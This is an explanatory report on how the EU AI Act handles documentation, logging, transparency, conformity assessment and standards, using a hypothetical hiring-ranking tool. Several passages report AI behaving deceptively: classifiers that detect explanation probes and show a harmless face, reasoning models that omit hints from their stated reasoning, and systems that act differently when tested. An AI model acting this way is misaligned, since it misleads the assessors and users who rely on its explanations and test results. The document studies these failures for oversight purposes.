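- **General information:** the developer, the model, the types of content and the approximate amount of each. For text there are only three size bands, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words).
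- **Sources:** large public datasets by name, and descriptions of licensed, scraped, user and synthetic data. For scraped data, developers list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
- **Processing:** how the developer respected copyright holders' objections and removed illegal content.

Copyright was a main reason for the rule, and a newspaper can use the summary to find out whether a developer scraped its site. The summary is much less useful to the ranking firm. A list of domains doesn't show whether the model has learned to associate older workers with lower ability, and the template doesn't include quality scores or tests for bias. The firm would learn more by testing the model's output. Standards may be moving in that direction. Portail Qualité lists ISO/IEC 25590, guidance that SC 42 is developing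 on the quality of generative AI's output.

### Is the documentation accurate, and does anyone use it?

No one can measure how well developers document data under Article 10, because its duties do not apply yet. The best evidence comes from public datasets, whose creators document them voluntarily.

Licence information for datasets is often missing or wrong. An audit published in 2024 by the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their origins. On popular hosting sites, more than 70% of the datasets had no stated licence, and the error rate for licences exceeded 50%. Statements about representativeness or bias require more judgement than recording a licence and are harder to check, so there is little reason to expect them to be more reliable.

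The evidence on use is more mixed. Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou examined 7,433 dataset descriptions on the sharing platform Hugging Face in 2024. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had a description that filled in every suggested section, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads. Good documentation may attract users, but popular datasets also tend to have larger teams with more time to write it, and a download doesn't show that anyone read the description. The sections on how to use the data responsibly, where creators would warn about bias, had the least content.

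The AI Act gives developers a stronger reason to be accurate, since an authority can demand their documentation and penalise them for breaches. But it also removes a check that exposed errors in public datasets, where outsiders could compare the descriptions with the data. The ranking firm has to hand over its documentation only when an authority makes a reasoned request, so if none does, a mistake in its records could go unnoticed for years.

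## What must be disclosed about how an AI system works?

The AI Act's transparency duties differ by audience. The ranking firm can keep its data records private until an authority asks for them, but it must give employers some information along with the tool.

| Audience | What the Act gives them | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities | Technical documentation and logs, on request (Articles 11 and 12) | 2 December 2027 for hiring tools |
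| Employers and other deployers | Instructions for use, with limits and accuracy figures (Article 13) | 2 December 2027 for hiring tools |
| The public | Notice that they are dealing with AI, and labels on some AI-generated content (Article 50) | 2 August 2026, with extra time for some older systems |

### Documentation and logs for authorities

The firm must write its technical documentation before it sells the tool, keep it up to date and hold it for ten years. Annex IV of the Act lists the contents, including the system's design, data, tests and risk controls. Small and mid-sized companies may use a simplified form, which the 2026 amendment requires the Commission to create, according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute.

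No standard deals with Article 11 alone. In its 2025 request, the European Commission told CEN and CENELEC to cover the article fully in the other standards, particularly the one on quality management. Adam Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the quality management standard has to address how a firm's procedures produce the documentation and keep it current.

Logs are records that an AI system makes automatically while it runs. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page lists three purposes for them: identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the developer monitor the system after release, and helping deployers monitor its operation. The article sets minimum contents for logs only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, so the developer of a hiring tool has to work out its own list. Remote biometric identification systems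 must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result.

The draft international logging standard gives it a method. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) makes risk the main basis for choosing which events to log, and groups the triggers into normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. It also describes the usual components of a log entry. Two entries about one job application might look like this:

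| Component | The tool scores the application | A recruiter changes the result |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | 2028-03-14, 09:42:07 (UTC+1) | 2028-03-14, 11:05:30 (UTC+1) |
| Source | Ranking model, version 3.2 | Recruiter 17 |
| Event type | Inference | User override |
| Content | Application 2071, scanned PDF, two pages read, score 61, rank 214 of 400 | Application 2071, moved to interview list, "foreign diploma is equivalent" |
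| Severity | Routine | Needs review |

The shared application number lets an investigator connect the two events. The draft requires this traceability only where it is technically feasible, relevant to the system's purpose and necessary to manage risk. The firm's documentation must also justify which events it logs and how precise the timestamps are, and specify what the tool does if the log runs out of memory. An assessor can check that these explanations exist, but it is harder to judge whether the firm chose the right events. The draft's introduction acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running.

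The contents list of the draft European standard on logging, published by DIN, includes a table of traceability levels, a summary of events to log and a clause on continually reassessing which events to log.

Developers must keep the documentation much longer than the logs. Under the Act's text as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, they must keep logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If a trade union notices in November that few older applicants got interviews in March, the relevant entries may already be gone. Keeping logs longer would mean storing more personal data about rejected applicants, so a standard could instead require firms to keep summary counts for each group. The developer's duties cover only logs under its control. If the tool runs on an employer's own servers, the authority may have to get the logs from the employer.

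Even a full technical log can miss how people worked with the tool. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that logging inputs, outputs, model versions and errors is not enough to satisfy Article 12 where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. In the example above, the log shows that recruiter 17 overrode the tool once, but not whether the other recruiters knew they were allowed to.

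### An instruction sheet for employers

Article 13 requires instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The list of contents on the European Commission's *Article 13* page could produce a sheet like this for the ranking tool:

| Item | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Ranking applications for software jobs in Spain |
| Accuracy | Puts 80% of suitable candidates in the top 20 when they send an ordinary file |
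| Conditions that affect accuracy | Only 40% when they send a scan |
| Performance for particular groups | 80% for suitable candidates over 55, but we tested only 50, so the true figure could be between 69% and 91% |
| Data | 20,000 past applications, with almost nobody returning from a career break |
| Interpreting the output | A score of 61 does not mean a 61% chance of doing the job well |
| Human oversight | Read a random sample of low-ranked applications and override the ranking where necessary |
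| Logs | How to export, store and read them |

An employer could act on most of these entries, for instance by asking applicants not to send scans. But the Act requires several of them, including the figures for particular groups, only "when appropriate" or "where applicable". A firm whose system performs poorly for older applicants has a reason to decide that such figures aren't appropriate.

A standard could close that gap by specifying when developers must report results by group. ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229* (2025) shows that CEN and CENELEC first planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight in one document. They have since given each topic its own part. The transparency part, like the accuracy part, is meant for every sector, according to StandICT.eu, so it probably won't name the groups that matter in hiring.

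The part on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, has also reached public enquiry, and DIN took comments until 7 October 2026. DIN's contents list includes training material, help with interpreting outputs, and functions for overriding or reversing a result. It also lists a clause on testing for automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's output. The ranking firm could place ten obviously misranked candidates in a list and count how many the recruiters notice. If recruiters who have read the instruction sheet notice no more than those who haven't, the sheet's warning about over-reliance isn't working.

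### Notice and labels for the public

Article 50 has the widest reach because it also covers systems that are not high-risk. The European Commission divides the article's duties between developers and deployers. Developers must design systems so that people know when they are interacting directly with AI, unless this is obvious. They must also add machine-readable marks to generated audio, images, video and text. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when using emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them. They must also label AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

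These duties began on 2 August 2026. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), developers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks.

The Commission's 2025 request for standards does not include one on Article 50. Instead, the Commission published *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) in July, and a code of practice gives technical detail. Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that the code generally calls for developers to use several layers of marking, and that fines for breaching the marking duty can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Such a mark helps people find out where an image came from, but not why the model produced it.

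Article 50 of the Act does very little for job applicants. Someone who uploads a CV doesn't interact directly with a tool that reads it later, although a candidate interviewed by a chatbot would. Article 26 fills some of the gap by requiring employers to tell applicants when they use a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. The firm that makes the tool must also register it in an EU database, but private employers need not register their use of it, so an applicant could look up the tool without learning who uses it.

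Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. According to Taylor Wessing's summary, the employer must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision on request. Article 13 requires the developer to describe the tool's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable". An employer could therefore owe an applicant an explanation that the tool cannot provide.

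### Checklists and grades

Two published standards organise disclosure differently. One is ISO/IEC 12792, which CEN and CENELEC adopted as *EN ISO/IEC 12792* (2025). Its taxonomy groups the things an organisation might disclose into four levels: the system's social and environmental context, the system itself, its models, and its datasets. The ranking firm could use it to find omissions in its instruction sheet.

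The list does not determine what the firm must disclose, because an organisation may weigh the costs and benefits of disclosing each item. The standard gives proprietary source code as an example of something it may be inappropriate to release. Two firms could therefore use the same taxonomy and publish very different amounts.

IEEE 7001, from 2021, grades transparency instead. It sets separate scales for users, the public, certifiers, accident investigators and legal experts, running from 0 for no transparency to 5. Winfield, Booth, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, described the draft scale for users:

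1. The user receives a manual with general principles and example scenarios.
2. The user can practise with interactive training material.
3. The user can ask why the system just did something.
4. The user can ask what it would do in a given situation.
5. The system explains itself continuously and adapts to the user.

A buyer could put "level 3 for recruiters" in a contract. A tester could easily check that the tool has a button that produces a reason, but would find it much harder to check that the reason is true.

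### How much do developers disclose?

Nobody can yet measure compliance with Articles 11 to 13, but researchers have studied what large AI developers publish about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) scored companies out of 100. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of that fall may come from new companies and tougher questions, so it doesn't prove that the same firms became more secretive. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Since IBM could disclose nearly everything on the list, the low scores probably reflect the companies' choices more than technical difficulty.

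Disclosure about agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, also has large gaps. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of 30 agents. These findings support mandatory disclosure, because voluntary disclosure has left out information that buyers would want. They provide little evidence about whether the published information is useful.

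### Can a complete file explain a decision?

A firm could complete every document described so far without anyone learning why application 2071 scored 61. The European Commission justifies the Act partly on the ground that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, and gives hiring as an example. A neural network's score comes from calculations with millions or billions of numbers. Even publishing all of them would not help an applicant understand the score.

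Explanation methods are meant to bridge this gap. The appliedAI Institute guide *Transparency and Provision of Information* recommends them for meeting parts of Article 13. Many work by changing the input and observing the output, which can mislead even in a simple case. For example, the tool might add 6 points if a candidate has a certificate, five years' experience or both. For a candidate with both, removing either one leaves the score unchanged, so a method that removes one item at a time would report that neither mattered. Another common method, Shapley values, averages each item's effect over every order in which the items could be added, and would credit each with 3 points. Both calculations are correct, but a recruiter would draw different conclusions from them.

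A developer can also exploit explanation methods to hide discrimination. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard, Jia and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that discriminated on real data but appeared harmless when examined with two popular explanation tools. The classifiers detected the artificial inputs that such tools generate and used a different, harmless model to respond to them.

Language models can write their own explanations, which are easier to read but not necessarily more faithful. An explanation is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and checked whether models that switched to the hinted answer mentioned the hint in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25%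 of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are nearly two years old, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

Looking inside a model can also show that its explanation of an answer doesn't match how it computed it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

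A ranking tool built on a language model could therefore attribute a low score to a missing certificate when the actual cause was a career break. A standard could require the firm to test for this by adding a career break to a set of CVs, selecting the cases where the score fell, and counting how often the tool's explanation mentioned the break. If only 50 of 200 explanations mentioned it, at least three quarters would be unfaithful for that feature. The test needs no access to the model's internals, but it covers only the features that someone thought to change.

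European data protection law already recognizes that disclosing more detail does not necessarily explain a decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that a person in this position has a right to an intelligible explanation of how the system used her data, and that a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough. It suggested that showing how different data would have changed the result might suffice. A firm can do this for a neural network by rerunning the application with one fact changed. However, the right applies to automated decisions, so it may not help a job applicant if a recruiter made the actual choice.

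### What records can prove without an explanation

Many investigations don't require knowing how the model works internally. If the log for a rejected applicant shows "zero pages read", the tool failed to open the file, and the firm can correct the mistake. If the share of older applicants on shortlists drops from 20% to 14% in the week the firm installs a new version, an investigator with the version numbers knows to examine the update. A guide to record-keeping from the appliedAI Institute suggests logging user changes alongside inputs and outputs, which also lets investigators check what people did. If a recruiter rejected 380 applications in two minutes, or about a third of a second each, investigators have reason to doubt the employer's claims about human oversight.

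Records also matter in court. Under EU discrimination law, an applicant who establishes facts that suggest discrimination can shift the burden of proof to the employer. Selection rates calculated from logs could supply those facts, but applicants often cannot get this information. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected candidate had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, although a judge could hold the employer's refusal to disclose any information against it.

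The EU's new product liability directive gives injured people more help by letting courts order a company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The directive applies to software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient hurt by an AI medical device could benefit, but the directive covers only injury, damaged property and lost data, not a lost job opportunity.

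These uses only partly answer the objection. Logs can establish what happened and who was responsible, but an applicant who wants to know what to change in the next application still needs a faithful explanation. Article 12 also gives applicants no access to the logs, so an authority or a court has to ask for the entries before the firm deletes them.

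## Who checks compliance, and what does a certificate show?

An authority may not see the ranking firm's logs and documentation until something has gone wrong. Before the tool goes on sale, the firm itself decides whether the tool complies, through a procedure that EU law calls a conformity assessment.

### Who assesses which system

A developer either assesses its own system, under "internal control", or has a notified body examine its quality management system and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Article 43* page explains when each route applies. The July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, changed the rules for AI in regulated products.

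| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit and the other Annex III uses outside biometrics | The developer |
| Biometrics, if the developer has fully applied the harmonised standards | The developer or a notified body, as the developer prefers |
| Biometrics in all other cases | A notified body, or a market surveillance authority if the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority or an EU institution |
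| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, with the AI Act's requirements added to the assessment |

A manufacturer that adds AI to a product can still assess it without a notified body if the product's own law allows self-assessment based on harmonised standards. To use that option, the manufacturer must also apply standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

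According to the Act's recitals, self-assessment is widely used because professional certifiers have limited experience with AI risks outside product safety. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to hiring and the other Annex III uses, but it must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Developers don't publish their assessments, so evidence on how well self-assessment prevents harm will have to come largely from authorities' investigations.

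### From self-assessment to CE marking

*Annex VI* requires the ranking firm to make three checks:

1. **The quality management system meets Article 17.** The firm can use EN 18286 for this.
2. **The technical documentation shows that the tool meets the product requirements.** The firm compares its results on bias, robustness and so on with the Act's duties, for now without a cited standard to help.
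3. **The documentation matches what the firm did.** If the robustness results come from version 3.1 and the firm is about to sell version 3.2, it has to repeat the tests or show that the old results still hold.

The firm then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for compliance, and keeps the declaration for ten years. It registers the tool and adds the CE marking, which can be digital for software. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the marking. The ranking tool's marking will have no number, so an employer can tell that the firm did the assessment itself.

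Annex VI doesn't require whoever makes these checks to be independent of the people who built the tool. In a firm of 30, one engineer could design the bias test, run it and approve the result. The firm could hire an outside auditor, but would still have to make the legal declaration itself.

### What a notified body can see

If a developer of face recognition needs a notified body, it may choose any suitable one but cannot send the same application to two at once. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, the notified body first assesses the developer's quality management system and then the technical documentation. Where it needs to, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data. If the developer's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it must carry out adequate tests of its own.

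A notified body can still get access to the trained model only as a last resort, and it must give reasons. This restriction may matter little for measuring error rates, since assessors can test a face recognition system on their own photographs without inspecting the model. It matters more if a system behaves differently when it detects a test, because the results may then give assessors no grounds for requesting access.

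If the training data fail the requirements, the developer has to retrain the system before applying again. If everything passes, the notified body issues a certificate, which lasts up to four years for biometric systems. The body then audits the developer periodically and may test the system again.

The developer normally chooses and pays the notified body, so an assessor that often refuses certificates could lose customers to a more lenient one. The Act requires notified bodies to be independent, competent and free of conflicts of interest (DATUREX, *Recital 126*). Such rules can stop an assessor from owning shares in a client, but they don't remove its interest in attracting clients.

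The 2026 amendment reduces that problem for some systems. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for the outside assessment of a biometric system if the same company makes both the system and the general-purpose model it is based on, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The developer applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body, so the developer apparently no longer chooses the assessor, though it still pays for the assessment.

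### Few assessors are ready

Notified bodies also need the right expertise. The European Union's amendment introduced a list of codes that define what each body may assess. Some codes cover uses, such as emotion recognition, and others cover technologies, such as systems that process text, images or sound. Generative AI and emerging technologies, including AI agents, have separate codes. A body that knows medical devices well might therefore lack the designation for a device that uses a language model.

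Few if any notified bodies appear to be ready in late 2026. After Parliament and the Council had agreed on the amendment, Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, said it expected that designation under the AI Act might be able to start in early 2027, once the EU and its member states had adopted the necessary rules. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states are late in appointing the authorities that designate assessors. Neither source gives a total, and Team-NB's forecast concerns medical devices, so a country could have moved faster for biometrics.

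Team-NB warns of bottlenecks before the rules for AI in products begin in August 2028. Its members know the procedure from earlier product laws, though they would also benefit from more time. The amendment gives them some by letting notified bodies that already work under a product law assess AI in products covered by that law, if authorities have checked them against certain AI Act requirements, including on independence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

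Developers of stand-alone biometric systems have no such fallback, because no earlier product law created assessors for them. Their duties also begin sooner, in December 2027, so the market could still be blocked, which is what the EU postponed the rules to avoid.

### What happens when the system changes

A developer needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If the ranking firm built its tool for software jobs and starts selling it to hospitals to rank nurses, it has changed the intended purpose.

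Retraining is harder to classify. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the developer planned and documented in advance don't count as substantial. According to CMS, the October 2025 draft of EN 18286 would require such a plan to cover how the developer makes and numbers each change, the criteria for accepting it, and the cumulative effect of all the changes.

Small changes can add up. Suppose the ranking firm accepts any monthly update that lowers the share of suitable candidates in the top 20 by no more than half a percentage point. Twelve such updates could reduce the share from 80% to 74%, even though each one met the limit. The firm can prevent this by comparing each update with both the previous month's version and the one it originally assessed.

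A developer with a certificate must tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether the change requires a new assessment. The ranking firm decides this itself. The Commission plans to issue guidelines on substantial modification, according to a document on IPEX, a site where European parliaments exchange information.

### What authorities can do later

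For self-assessed systems, the main outside check comes after sale. Each member state must appoint at least one market surveillance authority, which can investigate systems and enforce the rules. *Article 74* gives these authorities full access to a developer's documentation and datasets where they need it. They can also demand the source code if they need it to assess conformity and other methods have proved insufficient.

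An authority can require a developer to correct a system, withdraw it from sale or recall it. Under Article 82, it can also order measures against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Legislators therefore recognized that a compliant system could be dangerous.

Bodies that enforce equality law can help start such a case. Under the 2026 amendment, they obtain the developer's documentation through the market surveillance authority, which must request it from the firm if necessary. An equality body that receives several complaints about the ranking tool could use this power, which individual applicants lack, to see the bias tests.

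National authorities supervise the ranking firm even if it builds its tool on another company's language model. The AI Office would supervise instead if the company that made the model also sold the hiring tool, or if the tool were part of a very large online platform. In either case, a regulator examines the tool only if someone notices a problem or selects it for inspection, so many self-assessed systems may never be examined by a regulator.

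### What EN 18286 requires of a firm

An authority that does inspect the ranking firm will probably start with its quality management system. The enquiry draft of EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), treats quality as meeting every duty that the AI Act places on developers. ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, focuses instead on satisfying customers. A hiring tool that satisfies employers could still fail on quality under EN 18286 if it discriminates unlawfully.

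CMS matches the draft's clauses to all thirteen elements of Article 17. For the ranking firm, the work would include:

- **Strategy:** list the legal duties that apply at each stage, choose a standard or other method for meeting each one, and record any gaps.
- **Responsibility:** have top management set the policy, provide resources and decide who answers for what.
- **Design:** turn each legal duty into a requirement that someone can test, and link it to the test results.
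- **Suppliers:** assess the companies that provide data or components, and verify what they deliver.
- **Incidents:** report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days, or sooner if someone dies or critical infrastructure is involved.

The draft also has an annex of guidance on consulting affected people, such as job applicants, about fundamental rights. BSI, the British standards body, describes the published text in *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), which lists much the same subjects as the draft.

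The links between duties, requirements and results let an auditor pick one duty and follow it through to a test. But EN 18286 leaves most of the detail about the product to other standards, such as those on datasets, bias and cybersecurity. A firm that follows it can show that it has a procedure for choosing, running and recording a bias test, but this does not establish that the test was good or that the tool treats applicants fairly.

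### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

Many firms already hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard the bank asked for. It has a similar structure, with clauses on leadership, planning, competence and improvement.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Help an organisation manage AI responsibly while pursuing its own objectives | Help a developer make each AI system comply with the AI Act |
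| Meaning of risk | The effect of uncertainty, usually on the organisation's objectives | Possible harm to health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Main focus | The organisation | Each AI system, and the processes behind it |
| Legal effect | No presumption of conformity | Cited, although it is unclear whether the presumption extends to Article 17 |

The European Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 because the two differ on risk and on their overall aim, and in practice these differences reinforce each other. Suppose the ranking firm finds that its tool gives low scores to people returning from a career break. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the firm to consider the effects on those people, but it lets the firm set its own criteria for which risks to accept. The firm might therefore delay a repair because no customer has complained. Article 17 requires a system that ensures compliance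 with the Act, so the firm cannot accept a breach on commercial grounds.

The international standard also omits some of the EU's specific duties. According to CMS, the European draft adds serious-incident reporting, monitoring after sale and technical documentation.

A firm with a certificate can still reuse much of its work, such as training records and supplier checks. Annex D of the draft maps the two standards to each other, and BSI recommends using it to extend an existing system. BSI sells both standards, but the advice makes sense for a small firm that would otherwise keep two sets of procedures. The bank can keep asking for ISO/IEC 42001, as long as it doesn't treat the certificate as proof that the tool complies with the AI Act.

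### Following a process and performing well

Both standards mainly concern process. An auditor can use them to establish that the ranking firm planned its tests, recorded the results and acted on them. To find out how well the tool performs, someone has to measure what it does, for example by counting the suitable older applicants it leaves out of the top 20.

Certification bodies already treat certifying management systems and certifying products as different kinds of work. JTC 21's technical report on conformity assessment, iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists ISO/IEC 17021-1 for bodies that certify management systems and ISO/IEC 17065 for those that certify products. It identifies ISO/IEC 17065 as the preferred basis for outside assessment of high-risk AI.

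| Document | Who issues it | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | The organisation's AI management passed an audit | Whether any of its products meets the AI Act |
| Audit report on EN 18286 | An auditor the firm hires | The firm has the required procedures and follows them | Whether its tool is accurate, robust or fair |
| Notified body's certificate | A notified body | An outsider judged that the system meets the Act | How it behaves outside the conditions examined |
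| CE marking without a number | The developer | The developer declares that it complies | Whether anyone else would agree |

The main argument for process standards is that nobody can test software completely. A form with just 40 yes-or-no questions has about 1.1 trillion possible sets of answers, and a CV has far more. According to the technical report, this problem led notified bodies under the EU's earlier medical device rules to expect software manufacturers to have their whole quality system assessed, because checks on the finished product gave too little assurance. The current rules no longer require this, but no manufacturer of such devices is known to have chosen a route without it, according to the report. This shows what experienced assessors prefer, but it doesn't show whether patients are safer.

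Process standards also suit products that change often, because a sound procedure for testing updates can cover later versions of the ranking tool, while a test result applies to only one. An auditor can also check a procedure without being an expert in every kind of model. ANEC, the consumer organisation, supports EN 18286 partly for this reason. According to CEN-CENELEC, the standard turns legal duties into practical processes that people can verify, which should give consumers stronger safeguards against unsafe or unfair AI.

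But a diligent firm can still produce a harmful tool. The ranking firm might write a careful test plan, meet every limit in it and keep perfect records, but never think to test for career breaks. An auditor who compares the records with the procedure would find nothing wrong. Auditors can also miss failures to follow the procedure, because they check samples. If the firm skipped the required tests for 20 of its 200 changes, an auditor who checked 20 changes at random would have about an 11% chance of missing all 20 failures.

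Performance standards share part of this weakness, since a product test also covers only what somebody thought to include. A good process at least gives the firm a way to learn from its mistakes, because the firm has to monitor the tool and investigate complaints. More importantly, though, a performance standard with a fixed pass mark can fail a developer that did everything carefully. Under a process standard, that developer would normally pass, even if the limits it chose were too lenient.

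## Have mandatory standards reduced harm?

The AI Act's high-risk duties have not started, so evidence on whether mandatory standards reduce harm has to come from a New York City law on hiring tools and from older standards for workplace safety, the environment and computer security. Most of those older standards are voluntary, which makes their effects harder to measure.

### New York City's bias audits

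New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, is the closest existing parallel to the EU's rules on hiring tools. An employer that uses software to help decide whom to hire or promote in the city must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, although it may have to defend that result under discrimination law.

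For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers confirmed 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. Most of the employers had hired Cornell University graduates, so the sample is weak evidence about shops or warehouses.

Employers judge for themselves whether the law applies to them, so these figures don't show that 95% of the employers broke it. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the ranking firm's tool. One interviews the top 20 candidates on the list and has to publish an audit. The other gives the score the same weight as a recruiter's opinion and can conclude that the law doesn't apply.

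An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is breaking the law. The researchers call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The ranking firm cannot exempt itself from the AI Act in this way.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the four-fifths mark, but the published audits may not be typical. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below the mark, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A low published ratio can help a rejected candidate sue, while the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day.

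*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger set of 116 audits and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. This is compatible with the earlier finding because each audit reports many ratios. The earlier 386 ratios came from 13 reports, about 30 per report, so the nine low ones could be spread across as many as nine reports.

The larger study also gives reasons to distrust the numbers. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Some auditors used invented test data, including scores from a random number generator. For tools that score candidates, the law compares how many people in each group score above the median. In a list of 400, that means the top 200. If a recruiter reads only the top 20, a group could do well in the audit and still have nobody in that 20.

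The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June 2025 and judged it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city agency had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The agency relied on complaints, but 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency.

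Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the hotline told one test caller to complain to the employer. They write for DCI, a consultancy that sells bias audits. By their account, the agency fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations but declined to set up a process for finding violations that no one has reported. The agency saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but that is weak evidence of compliance when most complaints do not reach it. Enforcement may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with more staff, a research division and an early focus on algorithmic decisions.

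None of this shows whether hiring in New York has become fairer. To judge that, researchers would need selection rates from before Local Law 144, or from similar employers it doesn't cover, and the law produces neither. It did let outsiders find errors by reading the audits.

### Separating the certificate from the firm

Other industries have decades of data on certified and uncertified firms, but comparing the two groups can mislead because firms that seek a certificate already differ from those that don't, a problem called selection bias. Suppose 100 careful workplaces each have 2 injuries a year per 100 workers, and 100 careless ones each have 6. Certificates that have no effect on safety go to 80 of the careful workplaces and 20 of the careless ones. The certified group then averages 2.8 injuries and the uncertified group 5.2, so certified workplaces have 46% fewer injuries even though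 certification prevented none.

In *Cause and effect?*, Dick, Heras and Molina-Azorín compared the finances of 268 Spanish firms certified to ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management, with those of 7,232 uncertified firms between 2000 and 2005. The gap in financial performance was wider before certification than afterwards, which suggests that successful firms sought certification rather than that certification made them successful.

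Researchers can reduce the problem by matching each certified firm with uncertified ones that were similar beforehand, such as in size and industry. They can then compare how much each group changed, a method called difference-in-differences. If injuries fall by 25% at certified workplaces and by 5% at their matches, researchers attribute roughly the extra 20 percentage points to the certificate. But if a new safety manager applies for the certificate and replaces the dangerous machines in the same year, the estimate will include the effect of replacing the machines, even with both methods.

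### Workplace safety

*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) used both methods to study OHSAS 18001, the process standard on which ISO 45001 was based. The study combined American injury records from 1995 to 2016 with data from large certification bodies. Ten such bodies supplied just over 1,300 certifications, according to the podcast *Organisational benefits of having a certified occupational health safety management system*.

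Safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification. After allowing for this, the researchers estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%, and cases involving a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%.

This is good evidence that a process standard can reduce harm. The injury figures come from a government survey that private firms must answer if selected, so neither the certifiers nor their clients chose which workplaces to report on. Certified firms might still under-record minor injuries to protect their certificates. If that explained the result, the effect should be smaller for cases serious enough to change someone's job, but it wasn't.

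In *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014) studied 211 listed American manufacturers and also found that safety improved significantly after certification, relative to expected performance. The gains were larger in firms with more complex and tightly linked operations. A comparison of three certified and three uncertified companies in Iran found no overall reduction in injuries, but six companies are too few to rule out a reduction.

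### Environmental management

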